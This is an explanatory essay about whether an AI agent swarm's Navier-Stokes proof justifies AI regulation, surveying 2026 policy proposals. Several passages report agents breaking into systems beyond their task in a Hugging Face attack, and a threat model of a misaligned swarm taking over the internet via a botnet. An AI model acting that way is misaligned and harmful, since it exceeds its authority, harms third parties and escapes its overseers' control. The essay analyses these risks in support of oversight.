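The proof is solid public evidence that a company can have a model much stronger than anything it sells, and that such a model can appear within days, but it is poor evidence that the model is dangerous. Most people who called for new rules that autumn relied on other evidence, mainly the summer's hacking incidents and AI's growing role in AI research.

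### Hasan's argument

According to the article's summary, AI outthought the world's elite mathematicians in under four days. This "shatters the myth that human expertise is untouchable" and warns policymakers that they can no longer put off regulating machines. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI outthought the best mathematicians in under four days.
2. Human expertise is therefore within AI's reach.
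3. Governments therefore have to regulate AI now.

The first step is nearly right. OpenAI's 88 hours come to three days and 16 hours. (OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, the date that Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) mistakenly gives for the agents' start.) "Outthought" slightly overstates what the agents did, because they extended a strategy that mathematicians in Madrid had published, and OpenAI's staff carried ideas from one group of agents to another. "Our role was like a bumble bee," the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts said in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Still, the agents finished a proof that no mathematician had finished.

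The second step is true if it means that AI can overtake experts in some fields, but this was already clear in 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion. One theorem cannot establish the broader claim that AI can overtake experts in every field, and Astra's failure on almost four in five freelance projects counts against that claim for now.

The third step, from superior skill to regulation, needs the further premise that the skill could hurt people or give someone too much power, and that existing rules would not deal with it. Chess programs, for example, have been stronger than any human player for about twenty years, and governments have seen no need to license them.

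### Indonesia's AI rules

Indonesia was still working on its rules for AI when the article appeared. On 11 June the communication and digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, had said that specific AI regulations were urgent, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). Twelve days later, *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (Widianto, 2026) described a presidential regulation with a roadmap for ministries and regional governments to adopt AI from 2026 to 2029. Its stated goal was economic growth, "especially in the president's priority programs", and the plans included a $15 billion free-meal scheme.

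The regulation was therefore largely a plan for using more AI. In Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026), the ministry likewise presented its AI rules as a way to encourage productive use.

The government was still preparing AI regulations on 17 July, including the roadmap and a set of ethics rules, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026). It is unclear whether either had taken effect by early December. Officials talked more about safety in the autumn. Antara News' *Indonesia urges 'safety by design' in global AI development* (2026) reported that in October Meutya backed "safety by design", which means building protections into a system from the start. Her deputy, Nezar Patria, called for strong measures against AI risks in Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026).

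The Jakarta Post's editorial of 21 September, *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), called it "fundamentally insufficient" to rely only on executive orders and administrative decrees for such a consequential technology. An Indonesian president can issue a presidential regulation without a vote in parliament, and a successor can replace it just as easily. A statute passed by parliament is harder to undo and, unlike a presidential regulation, can create criminal penalties.

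An Indonesian statute would not have affected the model that found the proof, however. OpenAI, an American company, used that model internally and did not offer it in Indonesia. The Indonesian government can set rules for a bank in Jakarta that uses AI to approve loans, but it has no authority to inspect an American laboratory. If the proof is a warning about unreleased models, only the United States can act on it directly, and other countries would need a treaty or an agreement with Washington.

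### What a checked proof reveals about risk

A machine-checked proof is among the safest things an AI model can produce. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model, and the theorem would still be true even if the model were badly misaligned. Most of what people ask AI for has no such check. A doctor who gets a wrong but plausible answer about a drug dose may discover the error only when the patient becomes ill.

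The theorem also harmed nobody. The mathematics magazine Plus reassured its readers that planes would not fall out of the sky.

The way OpenAI got the proof did harm some people. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their papers before they were ready, and outsiders still could not check whether OpenAI had trained a model on the pair's drafts. This is a good argument for a fairly modest law requiring AI companies to keep records of the customer data they train on and let an independent auditor see them. The Jakarta Post filed Hasan's article under keywords including "accountability" and "personal data protection", and the dispute supports rules on those subjects better than the theorem does.

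The best defence of Hasan's conclusion is that AI develops faster than governments regulate it. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, and eight days later agents running on it had the proof. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and received its powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026. In the United States, a presidential order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. The White House took two months to complete it and then would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

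Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the same point in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now wrote most of the code at the leading developers. The proof added a striking example to an existing argument.

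The proof added more to the case for monitoring unreleased models. Before September, outsiders mostly had to take a company's word that its internal models were stronger than its public ones, and companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate. Anyone could run the proof's Lean files and confirm that OpenAI had something capable of solving a famous open problem. Being so easy to check makes the proof excellent evidence of hidden capability, though weak evidence of danger.

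American and European rules did little to restrict an unreleased model, because the American review is voluntary and the EU's powers apply only once a model is on the market. OpenAI could train the model, run 10,000 copies of it and keep its existence secret, though it chose to announce the result.

How the agents worked also matters for risk. In the July attack on Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems that had nothing to do with their task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described them as a swarm that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could, in 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The Navier-Stokes run showed that a company could already organise about 10,000 agents,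 running a model stronger than Astra, around a single difficult goal.

But those agents did what OpenAI asked, on high-security computers without live access to the web. The run shows that a large group of agents can be very effective and gives no indication that this one was misaligned. Someone worried about such swarms can cite the proof only as evidence of what a later one might achieve, and needs the Hugging Face attack as evidence of bad behaviour.

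Rapid AI progress is a reason to regulate, but it also makes regulation harder. A government that hurried out detailed rules in September 2026 would have written them around Astra, and companies might have had far stronger models before the rules took effect. The speed of progress is therefore a stronger argument for rules that do not depend on a particular model's abilities, such as a duty to assess each new model before training it or using it internally, than for passing whatever law is ready.

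### Extinction, concentrated power and the September appeals

Other writers called for AI governance that month on different grounds. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argued that the world had managed risks ranging from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and now had to do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

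Robinson had wanted binding rules for some time. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, she said in a statement published by The Elders, a group of former leaders, that countries could not leave AI safety to voluntary agreements between companies and a few governments. She also signed a later declaration in which The Elders said the United Nations had an essential role and asked for a broader definition of AI safety that includes social, political and economic effects.

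The nuclear precedent suggests that countries can cooperate, but not that they will do so quickly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. It also helped that inspectors can measure uranium and detect when some is missing, whereas a company can copy a trained model to another computer without removing the original.

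Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti had proposed a treaty in June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders floated a ban on superintelligence on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its proof, and wanted the American government to work with others to prevent its development worldwide. He objected partly to the concentration of power, saying in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the future of humanity "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of ...".

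Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* answered Miotti's June article with the line "You can't ban something that doesn't exist", and traced the fear of runaway machines to science fiction. The line is wrong as a rule about treaties, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when no country had stationed any there. But the treaty's drafters knew what a nuclear weapon was, while a ban on superintelligence would need a test for when a model comes too close to it, and experts cannot yet agree on a test even for AGI.

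Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told AFP (2026) on 16 September, "We're losing control." By early December he had written an open letter asking employees of frontier AI companies to consider leaving. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) connected the letter with efforts to gain time for regulation and for AI that is safe by design. Bengio's request resembles what Coxon had just done, and it does not depend on any government. The request could backfire, though, if the employees who care most about safety are the ones who leave.

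Two further articles in the Jakarta Post show how differently people understood the problem. In *How to stop the AI-pocalypse*, the economist Kaushik Basu (2026) started from the fear of extinction, observing that anxiety about AI had taken "an existential turn" now that the industry's leaders were warning that it could end humanity. In *The real warning behind Guterres' AI alarm*, about an alarm raised by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, Febrian Ruddyard (2026) stressed who controls the technology. Ruddyard argued that AI was moving global power into fewer hands, and that countries like Indonesia could either build their own capability and help shape the technology or become "mere consumers".

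| Who | What they ask for | From whom | Main evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan | Regulation without further delay | Policymakers | The Navier-Stokes proof |
| Robinson and Üzümcü | Global governance of AI's existential risk | The international community | Past success with nuclear weapons and disease |
| Miotti | A ban on superintelligence | Governments | Earlier "warning shots" and the risk of extinction |
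| Sanders | A ban on superintelligence | The United States, working with other countries | A few companies would otherwise decide humanity's future |
| Bengio | To consider leaving their jobs | Employees of frontier AI companies | People are losing control of AI |
| Ruddyard | National AI capability and a say in AI's direction | Countries such as Indonesia | Power is moving into fewer hands |
| Basu | Prevention of an AI catastrophe | – | Warnings from the industry's leaders |
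| Amodei | Slower gains in capability, with outside evaluators | AI companies and governments | AI-driven AI research and the Hugging Face attack |

Only Hasan used the proof as the main evidence. It would support Ruddyard's argument about the concentration of power even better, because that concentration was already visible in September, while an argument from extinction depends on predictions about how future systems will behave. OpenAI spent several million dollars and used a model that no university or foreign government could buy, so a mathematician in Bandung or Berlin with the same idea could not have made the same attempt.

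The remedies conflict, however. If Indonesia and other countries each build powerful AI, fewer people will depend on American companies, but more developers will be able to make something dangerous. Miotti's ban would reduce that danger, but it could also preserve the lead of the companies that already have the strongest permitted models, unless the treaty gave other countries access to them. "Governance" can therefore mean spreading AI more widely or stopping its development, and the proof gives governments no reason to prefer one over the other.

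### Amodei's plan to slow down

The most detailed proposal came from inside the industry, in Amodei's September essay, published the weekend after the proof. He gave two reasons other than the proof for slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents could do.

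The idea also predates the proof. Amodei had already signed the July letter in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) also listed Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the difficulty as one in which the companies believed progress might soon have to slow, but each feared being the only one to slow down.

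Amodei proposed three steps to get around this:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
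- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

He was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought the pauses proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models were capable enough to deceive people and hack computers, so researchers could learn much more from them. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

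Dave Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but did not want Amodei deciding the pace. Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A speed limit that the leading company helps to write could also preserve its lead. Amodei's evaluators would partly address this by letting outsiders see whether Anthropic was following its own rules, but they would not decide the rules.

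Emre Kazim objected that slowing AI down would not close the governance gap. In a guest column for SiliconANGLE, *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), Kazim compared Amodei's plan with SALT I, the 1972 nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither side trusted the other's word, and on-site inspections in the Soviet Union were politically unacceptable, so each monitored the other with satellites and other technology. Kazim concluded that agreement was desirable but verification was essential.

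Kazim argued that companies could accept verification because they can show more of what they do and still compete, whereas a slowdown would require them to do less of what makes them money. A slowdown would also require deciding who sets the pace, who judges whether someone has broken the limit and what happens when a country withdraws. Kazim still wanted governments to seek international agreements, but not to let human safety depend on them.

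This is a good reason to start with Amodei's first step, which Kazim supports, but a less convincing argument against slowing down. If evaluators found that a new model was unsafe, somebody would still need the power to hold it back. Verification also takes time, and inspectors who need three months to understand a model will always be behind if companies replace it every two months. Kazim also has an interest in the answer, since he co-founded Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software.

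The SALT comparison suggests that an AI agreement would be harder to verify. Satellites can photograph both missile silos and data centres, but a picture of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are serving chatbot customers or training a much stronger model. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposed a low-tech solution called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This could well detect a secret training run, but it requires on-site inspection, which Moscow and Washington could not accept in 1972, and it would expose the companies' most valuable secrets to a rival power.

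Slowing down together also carries a legal risk. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers tend to pay more or get less as a result. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to such an agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

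The theorem had no obvious bearing on the suit, which concerned what executives had said about slowing down. If anything, OpenAI's conduct that month would help the defence by showing that the company was competing hard. It had assigned 10,000 agents to the problem because it had heard that a rival might have solved it.

### What governments had done by early December

On 14 September, six days after the proof and Coxon's resignation, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press (2026). But on 4 October, the Washington Examiner reported, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

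The change of tone was limited. In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Those positions are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the administration's own document on the subject, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, advocated embedded evaluators across the industry.

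After a summit in September, the United States also announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. Its report started from the employees' July letter.

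Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries committed to keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. An incident channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other, but by December neither country had accepted a public limit on what its companies could build.

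Members of Congress proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared the three main proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
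| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

A requirement for approval before release would not have applied to the model behind the proof in early September, because OpenAI was not releasing it. Government evaluators inside the company could have learned about the model during training, and might have seen the agents at work. So the SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with what the proof revealed. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would have begun in mid-2028 even if Congress had passed it in December 2026. None of the three proposals was law, and each would need Trump's signature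 or enough votes to override a veto.

No American or Chinese official appears to have cited the proof as a reason for any of these steps. Trump was responding to fears of extinction when he made his "hoax" remark, and the incident channel makes much more sense as a response to the hacking cases than to the proof. The proof may still have made politicians take the companies' forecasts more seriously, but the summer's cyberattacks and a resignation post with more than 100 million views may have done the same.

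### Anthropic's training delay

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei argued that companies and governments had to slow down enough to steer safely, although he still thought a complete stop was neither feasible nor desirable. He came closest to mentioning the mathematical results when he wrote that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain", but he named no theorem there.

Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The risk assessments would have covered the model that found the proof, because companies would have to assess a frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei keeps asserting, without argument, that AI will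 turn out well if everyone does their job.

Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects that included alignment.

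Amodei considered six weeks a lot to give up. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he noted that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected the delay to slow the growth of AI's capabilities very little. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay, though Eli Lifland thought the model behind this figure somewhat underestimated the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November, which makes up for much of the lost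 time.

Lifland was more hopeful about waiting periods, in which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a wait of 14 days, and Amodei suggested that a law might start with 60 to 90. Lifland's group estimated the effects if companies observed such a wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
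|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The comparison is still informative because postponing one training run causes one delay, whereas a waiting period interrupts the cycle of self-improvement each time a better model appears.

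Lifland thought even the longer wait was too short. The group wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, because it expected making superintelligence safe to take many years, much longer than America's lead. Amodei thought the right choices could make the risks very small, and said little about needing China's agreement. They therefore disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, and the Navier-Stokes proof gives little guidance on that. It does suggest that AI could speed up the parts of alignment research that a computer can check, but nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" as a theorem in Lean.
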